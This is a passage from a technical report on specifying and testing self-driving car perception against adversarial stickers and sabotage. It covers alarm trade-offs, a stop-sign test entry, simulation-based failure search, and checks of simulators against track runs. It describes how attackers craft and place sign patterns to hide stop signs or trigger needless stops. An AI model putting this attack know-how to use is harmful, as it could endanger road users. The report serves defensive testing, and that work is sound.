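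A detector can be useful even if few of its alarms are real attacks, since a missed attack can do far more harm than a needless stop. With these figures, a fleet that stops for every alarm makes about 110 needless stops for each attack it catches. The detector therefore reduces total harm only if an average undetected attack is more than about 110 times as harmful as a needless stop. A carmaker could accept that ratio if each alarm caused only a brief slowdown, but would find it harder to defend if each alarm caused an emergency stop on a motorway.

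Even 0.001 false alarms per hour is a demanding target, equal to one in 108 million frames at 30 frames per second. The supplier should measure the rate in hours of driving, not calculate it from the per-frame rate, because false alarms in successive frames are probably no more independent than missed signs. If they were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of frames could roughly meet the target by requiring four flagged frames in a row, which would give a rate of 0.01⁴ per frame, or about 0.001 per hour. Showing a rate below 0.001 per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

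The example fleet would cover that distance within a third of a day, but only after release. The UN rules already require monitoring in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Before release, the supplier can run the detector on recorded drives that were not used to train it or set its threshold.

### When the attacker wants the alarm

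The main objection to this approach is that an attacker who wants to stop traffic only has to trigger the alarm, which is probably easier than making the car run a stop sign. In the tests by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, a simple attack on one network produced the clearest alarms, so a saboteur would have no reason to try anything more sophisticated.

If 20 cars from the fleet pass an altered sign in an hour and each blocks the lane for two minutes, the lane is blocked for 40 minutes. Tandon and colleagues describe an incident in San Francisco in 2023 in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once and blocked narrow streets. An attack could have a similar effect, although this incident was not one. A sticker that stops only certain cars could stay up for weeks, whereas anyone can see and remove a traffic cone that a saboteur puts in the road.

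A graded response limits the damage. The European Commission allows for this by including temporary limits on speed in its definition of a control strategy. If the car slows to 20 km/h for the last 80 m, it loses about 8 seconds, so the saboteur gains little. But a slower car can still run a sign it never recognises, and frequent slowdowns add up. One driving system in the *AD²* simulations had a cautious safety controller and held up better under attack than the other, but without any attack it completed only 74% of its route before running out of time.

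The car can also wait for confirmation. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) proposes that an obstacle should persist briefly before it triggers emergency braking. For automated parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) similarly allows a vehicle that only appears to have left its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error, to carry on once the system confirms that it is still inside. At 48.29 km/h, the car travels 13.4 m during each second of waiting, so a one-second wait would require the first alarm to come 49 m before the line instead of 36 m.

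Waiting for consecutive flagged frames also leaves the vehicle exposed to intermittent attacks. In the *AD²* simulations, blurring one frame in eleven cut one system's driving score from 100 to 36. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. A rule that requires four flagged frames in a row would never respond to that attack.

A limit on repeated stops protects traffic from a sticker that triggers the alarm in car after car. For example, after three stops at the same location in a day, the fleet could ignore alarms there until someone has inspected the sign. But an attacker who knows the rule could trigger three stops and then attack the fourth car. It is safer to limit only the stops, so that later cars still slow down when the alarm is triggered. The fleet could also avoid the location, but then a sticker could close a street to the fleet.

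Remote staff can shorten each stop. Under the EU rules, a remote operator may ask a stopped vehicle to move itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, moving 50 m takes 30 seconds. This works for occasional alarms, but if ten cars stopped at once and one operator needed three minutes for each, the last would be stopped for half an hour.

### Entries for the stop sign

The carmaker can add these provisional entries to the draft:

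| Entry | Provisional value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Profile A, plus a full copy of the attack detector | The result should also cover attackers who know of the detector |
| Detection | 95% of the approaches on which perception misses the sign | Meets P even if the sticker always hides the sign |
| Time to detect | Alarm at least 36 m before the line | Distance needed to stop at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay |
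| False alarms (F) | 0.001 per hour, over at least 3,000 hours | Ten a day in a fleet that drives 10,000 hours |
| Manoeuvre (M) | Brake at 4 m/s² to 20 km/h, then to a stop in the lane if the alarm persists | A brief false alarm costs seconds, not minutes |
| Risk of the manoeuvre | No stop inside a junction, on a rail crossing or in front of a fire station; a record of every stop and any conflict | The UN text does not require reports of unsafe stopping places |
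| Repeated alarms | At most three stops per place and day, then slowing only, until someone inspects the sign | Limits sabotage without switching off the whole response |

The tester then needs to run two searches with the same software and threshold. The first is for stickers that hide the sign without raising the alarm. The second is for stickers that leave the sign readable but make the car stop where it should not, such as a harmless-looking print on a lamp post. The second search needs its own pass mark, because the ordinary driving hours that F is based on include no deliberate attacks.

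## Turning a catalogue of attacks into a test specification

Besides the stop sign requirement, a carmaker will have similar ones for pedestrians, lane lines and false obstacles. One way to turn them into tests is to build a scenario-based catalogue. Each entry pairs an attack with a road situation and gives the parameter ranges and the expected vehicle response. An entry might begin: "A printed pattern covers up to 25% of a stop sign. A car approaches at 48.29 km/h and must stop before the line."

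A list of attack papers might record that the sticker attack RP2 targets camera detection and needs white-box knowledge, but not how fast the tester should drive or what counts as a failure. The tester often couldn't rebuild the attack either. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, at most 7 of 34 papers from security conferences came with source code, and only 1 of 12 papers on attacks against sensors did.

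### What a tester could run today

Shen and colleagues also built a simulation platform, PASS, and used it to run three published stop-sign attacks (RP2, SIB and ShapeShifter) on a straight urban road with a stop sign at a junction. They tested each attack in 45 cases, combining five speeds from 10 to 30 mph with three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph, although within 10 m it hid the sign in more than 90% of frames in every case.

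A slow car reportedly spends more frames in the range where the attack works, so its tracker eventually drops the sign. The camera in the running example captures about 67 frames over the last 10 m at 10 mph, but only 22 at 30 mph. The draft requirement fixes the speed at 30 mph, so it would have missed ShapeShifter's only success. PASS is close to a runnable catalogue, but its results apply to old attack designs. In simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a redesigned sticker made the car run the stop sign at 35 mph.

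Other sources classify attacks without specifying tests. MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI, unrelated to the lidar benchmark of the same name. Its *Physical Countermeasures* entry lists printed stickers and T-shirts, decoys, laser pointers and light bulbs. Its *Physical Environment Access* entry describes how attackers can influence a model by reaching the place where it collects data. Neither entry gives a size, a distance or an expected response. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it supplies terms for a catalogue entry but no test values.

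Lopez Pellicer and colleagues present three matrices as tools for threat modelling. One links attacks to stages of the AI life cycle, another to design weaknesses and their consequences, and the third to the perception, planning and control layers. A catalogue's owner could use the third matrix to check that the catalogue has at least one entry for every layer.

ISO 34502 (2022) is much closer to a test plan, but it covers natural disturbances and excludes cybersecurity. It describes scenario-based safety evaluation for automated driving on motorways, including scenarios in which rain, glare or a hidden object disturbs perception. A tester can still use these disturbances as conditions for an attack test, for example by testing a sticker against a low sun.

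The French project PRISSMA (2021–2024) worked on approving automated shuttles and other vehicles that use AI. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, sets out the project's final requirements. Two of them, one on robustness and one on resilience, require a supplier to describe the effect of adversarial attacks, but neither sets bounds on the attacker's capabilities, so a supplier could choose a weak attack. *Réalisation de la deuxième campagne d'essais d'évaluation en environnement contrôlé*, by Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues, reports on closed-road tests of repeatability, robustness and overfitting. Chopinet, Deniau and colleagues tested the security of the project's vehicle communications, and note that those tests do not directly target AI components. PRISSMA's rules for running an evaluation are more useful here than its treatment of attacks.

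Some resources are specific to vehicles. The *Automotive Threat Matrix*, from Auto-ISAC, the car industry's group for sharing security information, lists attackers' tactics and techniques drawn from validated attacks and reproducible research. It is intended for uses including penetration testing, but it is a taxonomy, so users have to choose the test values themselves. *CATI*, an open-source framework for attacks on vehicle cameras, includes trained automotive models because researchers often evaluate attacks on generic ones.

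*MetAdv* (2025) seems to be the closest thing to a runnable catalogue of attacks on vehicles from 2025 or 2026. The platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, and generates test cases aimed at the driving system under test. It runs them in a closed loop with simulated software, real hardware or a whole vehicle. A carmaker would still have to take the attacker's limits and the pass mark from its own requirement.

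| Material | Kind of disturbance | What a tester can run from it |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (PASS) | Deliberate | Three stop-sign attacks in 45 simulated cases each |
| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues | Deliberate | Nothing directly; helps find missing entries |
| MITRE (ATLAS) | Deliberate | Nothing directly; names techniques |
| NIST's taxonomy | Deliberate | Nothing directly; supplies terms for the attacker |
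| ISO 34502 | Natural | Perception scenarios, once the tester has set the values |
| Régnier and colleagues (PRISSMA) | Mostly natural | An evaluation procedure; no defined attack |
| Auto-ISAC | Deliberate | Nothing directly; helps plan penetration tests |
| *MetAdv* | Deliberate | 33 attacks, in simulation and with a vehicle |

Gupta and Passerone propose a benchmark that would link road events, such as a sudden lane change or a construction zone, to attack scenarios. They leave the benchmark to future work, but they list what a protocol should specify, and that list is a good start for choosing the fields of an entry. It includes the perception system, the attacker's knowledge and access, the severity of each disturbance, the defences in place, the number of trials and the statistical analysis.

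### From an entry to test runs

The tester first selects entries by operational design domain and by harm. A motorway system needs an entry for false walls but not the one for stop signs. PRISSMA's urban shuttle might drive at only about 20 km/h in open-road trials, so ShapeShifter's success at 16 km/h (10 mph) matters more to it than any result at 48 km/h. *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology*, a 2022 study that tested a real automated shuttle, also found that speed and attack parameters can guide the choice of tests. Among the remaining entries, the tester puts attacks that could injure someone ahead of those that would only delay traffic.

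Next, the tester fixes the parameters within the limits of the attacker profile and writes the concrete cases. Scenario-based testing usually describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario adds parameter ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. For example, "a car approaches an altered stop sign" is functional, adding "at 16 to 48 km/h" makes it logical, and specifying "at 48.29 km/h, on dry asphalt, with 25% of the sign covered" makes it concrete enough to run as a driving test.

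The number of concrete cases grows quickly. Running 59 approaches for each of the 45 combinations in PASS makes 2,655 approaches, which would take 177 hours at four minutes each. The tester can run all the combinations in simulation and repeat the worst few on the track.

Track tests should cover a few of the simulated cases, not just one, because the simulator may rank them wrongly. Shen and colleagues compared ShapeShifter's effect on detection in 20 real drives with its effect in simulation and found an average correlation of 0.75, which they consider sufficient for evaluating attacks of this kind. But a correlation shows only whether two series rise and fall together, so it would stay high even if the simulator made the sign easier to detect at every distance. Simulation can therefore help choose the cases, but track tests should decide whether the system passes. *Experimental Evaluation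 of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* likewise argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

### Physical props

The stop-sign test needs three signs: one clean, one with the optimised pattern, and one with a random pattern of the same area and similar colours. If the car fails to stop at both patterned signs, it probably has trouble with any partly covered sign. That is still a failure, because the random pattern is within profile A, but the supplier will need a different repair.

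A badly made or misplaced attack pattern can let a vulnerable car pass the test. Before the first run, the tester should measure the pattern's printed area and position, compare its colours with the design, and photograph the sign from the lane. A 10 mm placement error moves the pattern by less than a pixel at 25 m, where each pixel covers 12.5 mm of the sign, but by almost two pixels at 12 m. The tester should repeat the check after rain and at the end of each day, since a loose corner could change the result.

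The tester also needs evidence that the printed pattern works as it did in simulation. Suppose the pattern hid the sign in 80% of simulated frames, but the print hides it in only 5% of frames filmed on the track. The car may well stop every time, but the tester has learned little about an attacker who prints more accurately. The tester should record the result as "inconclusive" until they have found the cause of the drop or used up the profile's preparation time.

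### Repeats, conditions and the verdict

A series of 59 approaches supports the 95% figure only if the approaches are reasonably independent. If the tester drives them all in one afternoon, in the same light and lane position, they may provide little more evidence than a single approach. The tester should spread them over several days and vary the light and lane position within the stated limits. Testing clean and altered signs in random order also keeps the effect of a lower sun from being mistaken for an effect of the sticker.

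Each run is recorded as a pass, a fail or invalid. A run is invalid if, for example, the car was going too fast before it began to brake, since an extra 1 km/h adds about 0.8 m to the stopping distance on a dry road. Because a supplier will want to call failures invalid, someone who hasn't seen the outcome should decide whether a run is valid, using the speed, position and light records. If the safety driver brakes because the car has not, the run is a fail.

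### A full entry for the stop sign

The values come from the draft requirement and attacker profile A where these already have them. The others are provisional.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | STOP-01, catalogue version 1; next review in three months |
| Road situation | Straight, level road with a stop line and one stop sign 0.75 m wide; no other traffic; sign missing from the car's map |
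| Harm | The car enters the junction without stopping |
| Attack | Printed pattern that hides the sign or changes its class |
| Attacker | Profile A: up to 25% of the face, five pieces, full copy of the network and its defences, 100 hours of computing |
| Pattern | New for each software version; the one that most often makes the car cross the line in simulation |
| Human check | At least 18 of 20 licensed drivers identify the sign as a stop sign that applies to them |
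| Speed | 48.29 km/h, within 1 km/h until braking begins |
| Surface | Dry, and wet with measured friction |
| Light and weather | 5,000 to 18,000 lux at the sign, no direct sun, no falling rain |
| Lane position | Within 0.3 m of the lane centre |
| Props | Clean sign, altered sign, sign with a random pattern |
| Repeats | 59 approaches per surface with the altered sign and 59 with the clean one, over at least three days; 20 with the random pattern after any failure |
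| Expected response | A full stop before the line |
| Supporting measure | Perception reports the sign from the stopping distance until 10 m before the line, with no gap over 0.1 seconds |
| False braking | Less than 0.25 g on the same road without a stop sign |
| Pass | Every valid approach to the altered sign ends with a correct stop |
| Fail | Any valid approach to the altered sign ends without one |
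| Inconclusive | The print fails its check, the car misses the clean sign, or more than six runs in a series are invalid |
| Record | Software version, prop number and photographs, video, detections, speed, position, friction, light, and the reason for each invalid run |

If the car misses both the clean and the altered sign, the result is inconclusive about the attack, but the car has failed a more basic requirement. If the car never fails, completing the entry takes 236 approaches to a sign, or about 16 hours at four minutes each. The test could be repeated as STOP-02 at 16 km/h, if the carmaker adds that speed to the operating conditions. Dusk, night and direct sun also need their own entries.

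### When the supplier knows the test

If the catalogue contains fixed patterns, a supplier can train the network specifically to recognise them and pass the test. Régnier and colleagues therefore require that the final evaluation data stay secret from the supplier.

A secret test can be unfair if it also hides the rules, so the supplier should know the attacker profile, the road situation and the pass mark, and only the patterns should be secret. The tester also needs enough patterns, because a car that fails on 30% of new ones would pass a test of five 17% of the time, but a test of ten only 3% of the time. If a car passes with all the published patterns but fails with many withheld ones of the same size, the supplier has probably fitted the network to the catalogue.

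The patterns don't stay secret, since a supplier whose car has failed will reasonably ask to see the one used. Each failure can therefore use up a catalogue entry, so the tester needs replacements ready. Restricting access is also useful because a public collection of working patterns would help attackers.

Patterns made for one network may fail on another, as the 6.67% success rate on commercial cars showed. STOP-01 avoids this by requiring a new search for each software version. But a supplier that has the tester's search program can train the network against everything the program produces. This may make the network more robust in general, or only against that program's patterns, so the tester should withhold a second search method from the supplier.

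New patterns make results harder to repeat. Régnier and colleagues require that an independent party who repeats an evaluation with the same data and measures get the same results, though they concede that this is almost never possible in cybersecurity. A second laboratory using the same sticker and car should be able to reach the same verdict. If it repeats the search, it may find a more effective pattern, and the car may then fail. The carmaker should act on that failure, even though it would not mean that the first laboratory had made a mistake.

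### Gaps in the list

A car that passes every test in a catalogue has withstood only the attacks someone thought to include. A catalogue compiled from papers also reflects what researchers find convenient to study, and an attacker may prefer something else. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, half of the attacks changed the surface of an object, while only a few placed objects at chosen positions to fool lidar, for example by using a drone to hold up a board. None directly targeted prediction or planning.

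For the same reason, the car should have to pass every applicable entry, rather than a set share of the catalogue. A car that passes 23 of 25 entries scores 92%, but an attacker who knows the results will choose one of the other two. The catalogue should also have an open entry, in which the tester may try any attack within the profile's limits, including those on time and money. A successful attack then becomes a regular entry.

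### Keeping the catalogue current

Régnier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a new attack gets round each new defence within a few months. A yearly review would therefore be too slow for patterns, though it may be enough for road situations. The catalogue's owner could follow these rules:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The supplier has seen a withheld pattern | Move it to the regression tests and replace it |
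| A new attack within the profile works on a similar system | Add an entry within three months |
| A new attack works but exceeds the profile | Review the profile's limits |
| A fixed pattern fools no current system at two reviews in a row | Retire the pattern, but keep the road situation and search again |
| A car lacks the sensor or function under attack | Mark the entry as not applicable to that car, with the reason |

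Retired patterns should stay in the simulated regression tests, which cost little to run. Current cars may all withstand a pattern because of a particular defence, and a supplier who no longer has to pass a test for that pattern might remove the defence to save computing time.

Every result should include the catalogue version. The contract should also specify which version applies for acceptance, because a supplier can't price a test that may become harder after signing. The carmaker can still test cars already sold against newer entries, but the contract has to specify who pays for the repair if a car fails.

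## Searching for failures in simulation

The catalogue entry STOP-01 calls for the pattern that most often makes the car cross the line in simulation, but doesn't specify how to find it. Nobody can reliably guess the worst combination of light, fog and lane position either. *Falsification* is an automated search for a case in which a system breaks its requirement. The result depends on what the search may vary, how it scores each run and how many runs it is allowed, so a requirement that relies on falsification has to specify all three.

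### Varying the scene instead of the pixels

A PGD attack changes pixel values. Falsification changes things that have a meaning on the road, such as the height of the sun, and a simulator turns each choice into camera images. The permitted ranges form a semantic perturbation space. A modest one for the stop sign has eight dimensions:

| Variable | Illustrative range |
|---|---|
| Height of the sun | 5° to 60° |
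| Direction of the sun | 0° to 360° |
| Visibility in fog | 100 m to clear |
| Car's position in the lane | 0.3 m either side of the centre |
| Sticker's horizontal position | Anywhere on the sign |
| Sticker's vertical position | Anywhere on the sign |
| Sticker's rotation | 0° to 360° |
| Sticker's area | Up to 25% of the face |

Distance needs no row because each run covers the whole approach.

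*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit of the same name for searching such spaces. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. The search could change the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the neural network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed. A pixel search with a budget of 8/255 could not have changed the car's colour that much. Engineers can respond to this kind of failure, for instance by adding orange cars to the training data.

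The table leaves out the sticker's design, which has far more dimensions. A sticker 0.15 m square, divided into 1 cm cells with three colour values each, has 675 dimensions. The tester can design the print first, using many simulated conditions, then keep it fixed while searching for the worst light and fog, since an attacker also has only one print.

### Turning the requirement into a score

A search works better with a measure of how close each run came to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides this measure as a number, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if the run broke it. Specialists call this number "robustness", but it is unrelated to adversarial robustness, so "score" is a safer word in a contract.

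If the planner starts braking at a confidence of 0.75, the supporting criterion for the stop sign, which allows no gap in recognition longer than 0.1 seconds, becomes the following on a dry road:

> G( 10 m ≤ d ≤ 25.84 m → F[0, 0.1 s] (c ≥ 0.75) )

where d is the distance to the line and c the detector's confidence. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0, 0.1 s] means "at some moment in the next 0.1 seconds". To calculate the score, G takes the lowest value over time, F takes the highest value in its window, and c ≥ 0.75 becomes c − 0.75. In this example, the distance condition only decides which frames count.

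A window of 0.1 seconds contains four frames, so the score is the lowest peak confidence among all groups of four consecutive frames, minus 0.75. If the confidences are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the two groups peak at 0.9 and 0.8, and the run passes with a score of 0.05. If another weak frame of 0.5 comes just before the 0.8, one group peaks at only 0.5, and the run fails with a score of −0.25.

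Scoring the whole car by the distance left to the line when it stops would match the main requirement but guide the search poorly. A car that plans to stop 1 m before the line will usually do so whether it recognised the sign at 80 m or at 40 m. Nearly all passing runs would then score about 1 m, so the score wouldn't distinguish the runs that came closest to failing. The tester can use the perception score to guide the search and the car's behaviour to decide whether a run failed.

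Perception metrics and driving outcomes can disagree, however. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) gave two planners false descriptions of simulated traffic directly, without using camera images. They first hid one vehicle from the planner for a whole run. If this caused a crash, they repeatedly narrowed the time range to find the shortest disappearance that still caused one. They then changed the errors at random, keeping changes that improved the perception metrics while the car still broke a driving rule. They found errors that scored very well on those metrics and still made the planner fail.

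This doesn't show that a sticker could cause such errors, but a tester could use the same narrowing method to check the 0.1-second limit for the stop sign. Finding the longest harmless gap between 0 and 4 seconds, to the nearest frame, takes about seven runs.

### The search loop

Falsification repeats five steps:

1. Sample a scene from the semantic space.
2. Render what the camera would see.
3. Run the vehicle software, and let its braking and steering change the next image.
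4. Calculate the score.
5. Let an optimiser use the scores so far to propose the next scene.

VerifAI can take its scenes from Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program might place a car at a random offset of up to half a metre from the centre line of a lane, and each run produces a different scene that fits the description. A separate simulator runs the scene. VerifAI calculates the score, proposes the next scene and records failures in an "error table" with a column for each variable. The table would show, for example, whether most failures at the stop sign happened with the sun below 10°.

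The methods for choosing the next scene have different strengths:

| Method | How it chooses | Where it works well | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid sweep | Fixed steps in every variable | Two or three variables | The number of runs multiplies with each variable |
| Random sampling | Draws from the ranges | Estimating how common failures are | Ignores earlier results |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to the scores, then picks scenes that look bad or uncertain | Slow simulations with few variables | Can miss abrupt changes in the score |
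| Evolutionary search | Keeps the worst scenes, changes them slightly and combines them | Mixtures of colours, positions and yes-or-no choices | Often needs thousands of runs |
| Gradients through a renderer | Calculates which small change lowers the score fastest | Sticker designs with hundreds of values | Needs a renderer that allows this calculation; can get stuck |

Most driving simulators don't provide gradients. A common workaround is to take the sign's position from the simulator and paste the sticker into each image with a separate program. The gradient then only has to pass through the network and the pasting step, though the pasted sticker may lack realistic light and shadow. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Rossolini (2025) used driving simulators to develop patches against networks that label every pixel, and also worked on CARLA-GeAR, which generates images for comparing networks'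 robustness.

A grid search quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. Ten values for each of eight variables require 100 million runs. At 30 seconds per run, one computer would need about 95 years, and the tester would have to start again after a software update. In 100 hours, the same computer could complete 12,000 runs, enough for a grid with only three values per variable. "The supplier shall search for failures in simulation" is unverifiable because a supplier could comply with either 50 random scenes or 12,000 guided runs. The requirement has to state the search method and the simulation budget.

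### How much the method matters

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) compared three test-generation methods with the same budget. A simulated car drove past parked cars while a pedestrian crossed the road. The search could vary 16 parameters, including the colours of cars and clothes, the pedestrian's speed and whether there was fog. A full grid over these parameters would have needed about 31 billion runs.

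One of the three search methods was purely random. The other two began with a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every pair of values at least once. The array needed 47 tests to cover all 2,562 pairs, such as "fog and a white car". One of these two methods then continued at random from the most promising tests. The other used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps those that improve the result. The goal was to find "glancing" cases, where the car only just hit or missed something, because these show where safe behaviour ends. Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, the covering array with simulated annealing came closest to a glancing case on average, and purely random search did worst.

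In later work, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues ran 195 covering-array tests of a similar scene (*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, 2019). The car broke the rule against collisions in 67 of them. A guided search with up to 300 further simulations found only five more failures. The covering-array tests found most of the failures in this case, perhaps because failures were so common. In a different scene, at a junction, the guided search needed 58 simulations to find its first failure.

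### The same runs with two different rules

The choice of rule can matter more than the optimiser. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos of Arizona State University and Toyota simulated a car and two other vehicles on a three-lane motorway for 10 seconds per run, and checked every run against two rules. The collision rule only required the car to keep a minimum distance from the others. The second rule, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), defines safe distances and how a car must respond when they become unsafe, so a car that responds properly to someone else's mistake doesn't violate it.

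| How they chose the scenarios | Scenarios | Broke the collision rule | Broke RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 594 | 229 |
| Search guided by the collision rule | 1,000 | 980 | 594 |
| Search guided by RSS | 350 | 300 | 58 |

In the random set, 384 runs broke only the collision rule, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues set them aside as uninformative about the car. Another 19 broke only RSS, because the car drove dangerously without coming too close to anyone. A supplier could therefore report 594 failures under the collision rule or 229 under RSS from the same runs of the same software.

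Surprisingly, the last row shows that the search guided by RSS violated RSS in 17% of runs, compared with 23% for random sampling. An optimiser minimises the score and doesn't try to maximise the number of failures, so this doesn't make it useless, but the result gives no sign that it helped. One possible reason is that the RSS score combines distances, speeds and accelerations, which are hard to compare.

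None of these percentages is a failure rate for real traffic. The 980 failures in the second row mainly show that the optimiser kept returning to dangerous scenes.

A rule that checks only whether the car crossed the stop line would count scenes in which fog hides the stop sign from everyone as failures, so the formula should apply only where a competent driver could still read the sign. As with sticker designs, the tester would set a limit on fog beforehand and show the panel of drivers only the worst cases. Language models can now help write such formulas, as in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), but an engineer should check each draft on a few runs whose correct verdict is known.

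### From the simulator to the track

A simulated failure is useful only if the car also fails on the road. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic, VerifAI and a real car running Apollo to check whether simulated failures also occurred in reality. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitated on the road. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they paused. The score was the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, minus 2.5 m.

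About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of the cases on a test track with a dummy, 23 runs in all:

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%), including a collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

Simulation was useful for choosing track tests. With only eight runs, though, the true share of unsafe cases that carry over could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. In the one unsafe run in the second row, the simulator had predicted a minimum distance of 5.85 m, but the real car came within 1.94 m. A tester who repeats only the simulated failures would miss such cases.

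Some of the differences came from the vehicle software. When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same case five times, the car took a slightly different path each time. Only one of the six unsafe track runs was due to a perception failure, but it was the one with the collision. In that run, the software lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second.

Track tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day to complete about 25 runs. At 10 to 15 minutes per run, the 236 approaches in STOP-01 would take 39 to 59 hours instead of 16, although a stop sign should need less resetting than a moving dummy.

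None of these tests involved a deliberate attack, and stickers add another source of error. Biton and colleagues found that printing removed most of their patches' effect, but there are few measurements of this kind on roads. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) filmed a printed patch on a pedestrian from a car. The detector assigned a confidence above 0.9 to the person holding blank paper and missed the person with the patch. But the car was driving at about 7 km/h, and motion blur is much weaker at that speed than at 48 km/h. According to *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), few studies disturb the sensors of a real car while its software is driving.

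Small samples can also hide a gap between simulated and real results. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printed patterns for cameras that look down from the air. The attack had a 12.1% success rate in simulation, but the physical tests could only show that the real rate was at most 13.3%, so it could match the simulation or be near zero. The study also found that adding any object of similar size produced much of the apparent success against detectors, which is a good reason to simulate the random-pattern sign from STOP-01 as well.

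### When a realistic image is not enough

*AdvScene* points out that real photographs, such as the over 1,000 pictures of printed patches in APRICOT, make realistic test scenes but are tied to single images. A hand-built simulator scene is easy to vary but may not match any actual junction. *AdvScene* therefore reconstructs real places from photographs and tests a fixed patch in them under different viewing conditions.

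A synthetic image can look convincing and still mislead the tester. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use the same parts of a real scene and its synthetic copy. For each image, they calculated a small change that would shift the network's output and mapped where that change was strongest. They tested a steering network and two networks that find lane lines and drivable road, using synthetic images from ten generators.

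On 60 pairs of images from scenes not used to train the generators, the correlation between the two measures was close to zero for all three networks (between −0.07 and −0.02), which suggests that similar outputs do not imply similar evidence. The maps are uncertain, however, because a second way of calculating them ranked the generators differently for two of the networks. Safaei and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate.

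Suppose a detector relies on the word "STOP" on real signs and on the red octagon on simulated ones. It would recognise clean signs equally well in both settings, but a sticker over the word would impair recognition more on the road than in simulation. Comparing results on clean signs alone therefore can't validate a simulator for attack tests. Any validation also applies only to the network used, so a new network needs a new check.

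### If the search finds nothing

A search may find no failure because the car is good or because the optimiser is poor. *Testing “it” in an open world assumption* (Fainekos, 2023) presents Part-X, which estimates the probability that failing scenes exist even when the search has found none. In that case, a simple count of failures among random runs would give an estimate of zero. Part-X also divides the search space into regions and identifies the least safe ones. But any estimate of this kind depends on assumptions about the scenes between those tested, so it could still miss a failure that occurs only in a very narrow range of scenes.

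The tester can also check the search by planting a failure. In a copy of the vehicle software, an engineer switches off sign recognition for one narrow combination, such as a low sun together with a sticker near the top edge. If the search can't find this failure within its budget, a clean result for the real software is weak evidence. The tester should plant several failures of different sizes, because one large failure would be easy to find.

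The carmaker can add these provisional entries to the requirement:

| Entry | Provisional value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Space | The eight variables above | Anything outside them goes untested |
| Score | The STL formula guides the search; crossing the line counts as a failure | The car's behaviour decides the requirement |
| Print design | Gradient search, within the 100 hours of profile A | Too many colour values for the other methods |
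| Conditions | Covering array, then evolutionary search; 12,000 runs in all | About 100 hours at 30 seconds per run |
| Check of the search | Finds each planted failure in at least nine of ten attempts | Shows that the budget is large enough |
| Check of the simulator | 20 filmed approaches, half with a sticker, and simulated copies; first recognition within 3 m in at least 18 | The car covers 3 m in about 0.2 seconds |
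| Scope | This network, camera and simulator version, in the light and weather of the filmed approaches | The simulator may be less accurate in other conditions |
| Repeats | Five simulations of each of the ten worst scenes | The software may react differently each time |
| Track test | The ten worst scenes and ten narrow passes | Reveals errors of the simulator in both directions |

If the simulator fails its check, the tester can still use it to choose scenes for the track, but the supplier can't cite its results as evidence that the system meets the requirement. A simulated failure that doesn't occur on the track is not yet a breach of the requirement. The supplier should still have to explain the difference, because the cause may be a badly printed sticker or slightly different sunlight, and an attacker could print a better sticker or wait for the right light.

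## What random testing can and cannot show about an adaptive attacker

Suppose a supplier simulates 3,000 approaches to the stop sign, each with a randomly chosen sticker, lighting and lane position, and the car stops every time. If the car's true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent approaches is (1 − r)^3,000, which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 0.1%. The supplier can therefore state with 95% confidence that the car fails on at most one approach in a thousand. For a large number n of approaches without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

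The statement is correct, but it describes an average over the stickers and conditions that the supplier's program sampled. An attacker can choose the sticker and wait for lighting in which it works.

### The average and the worst case

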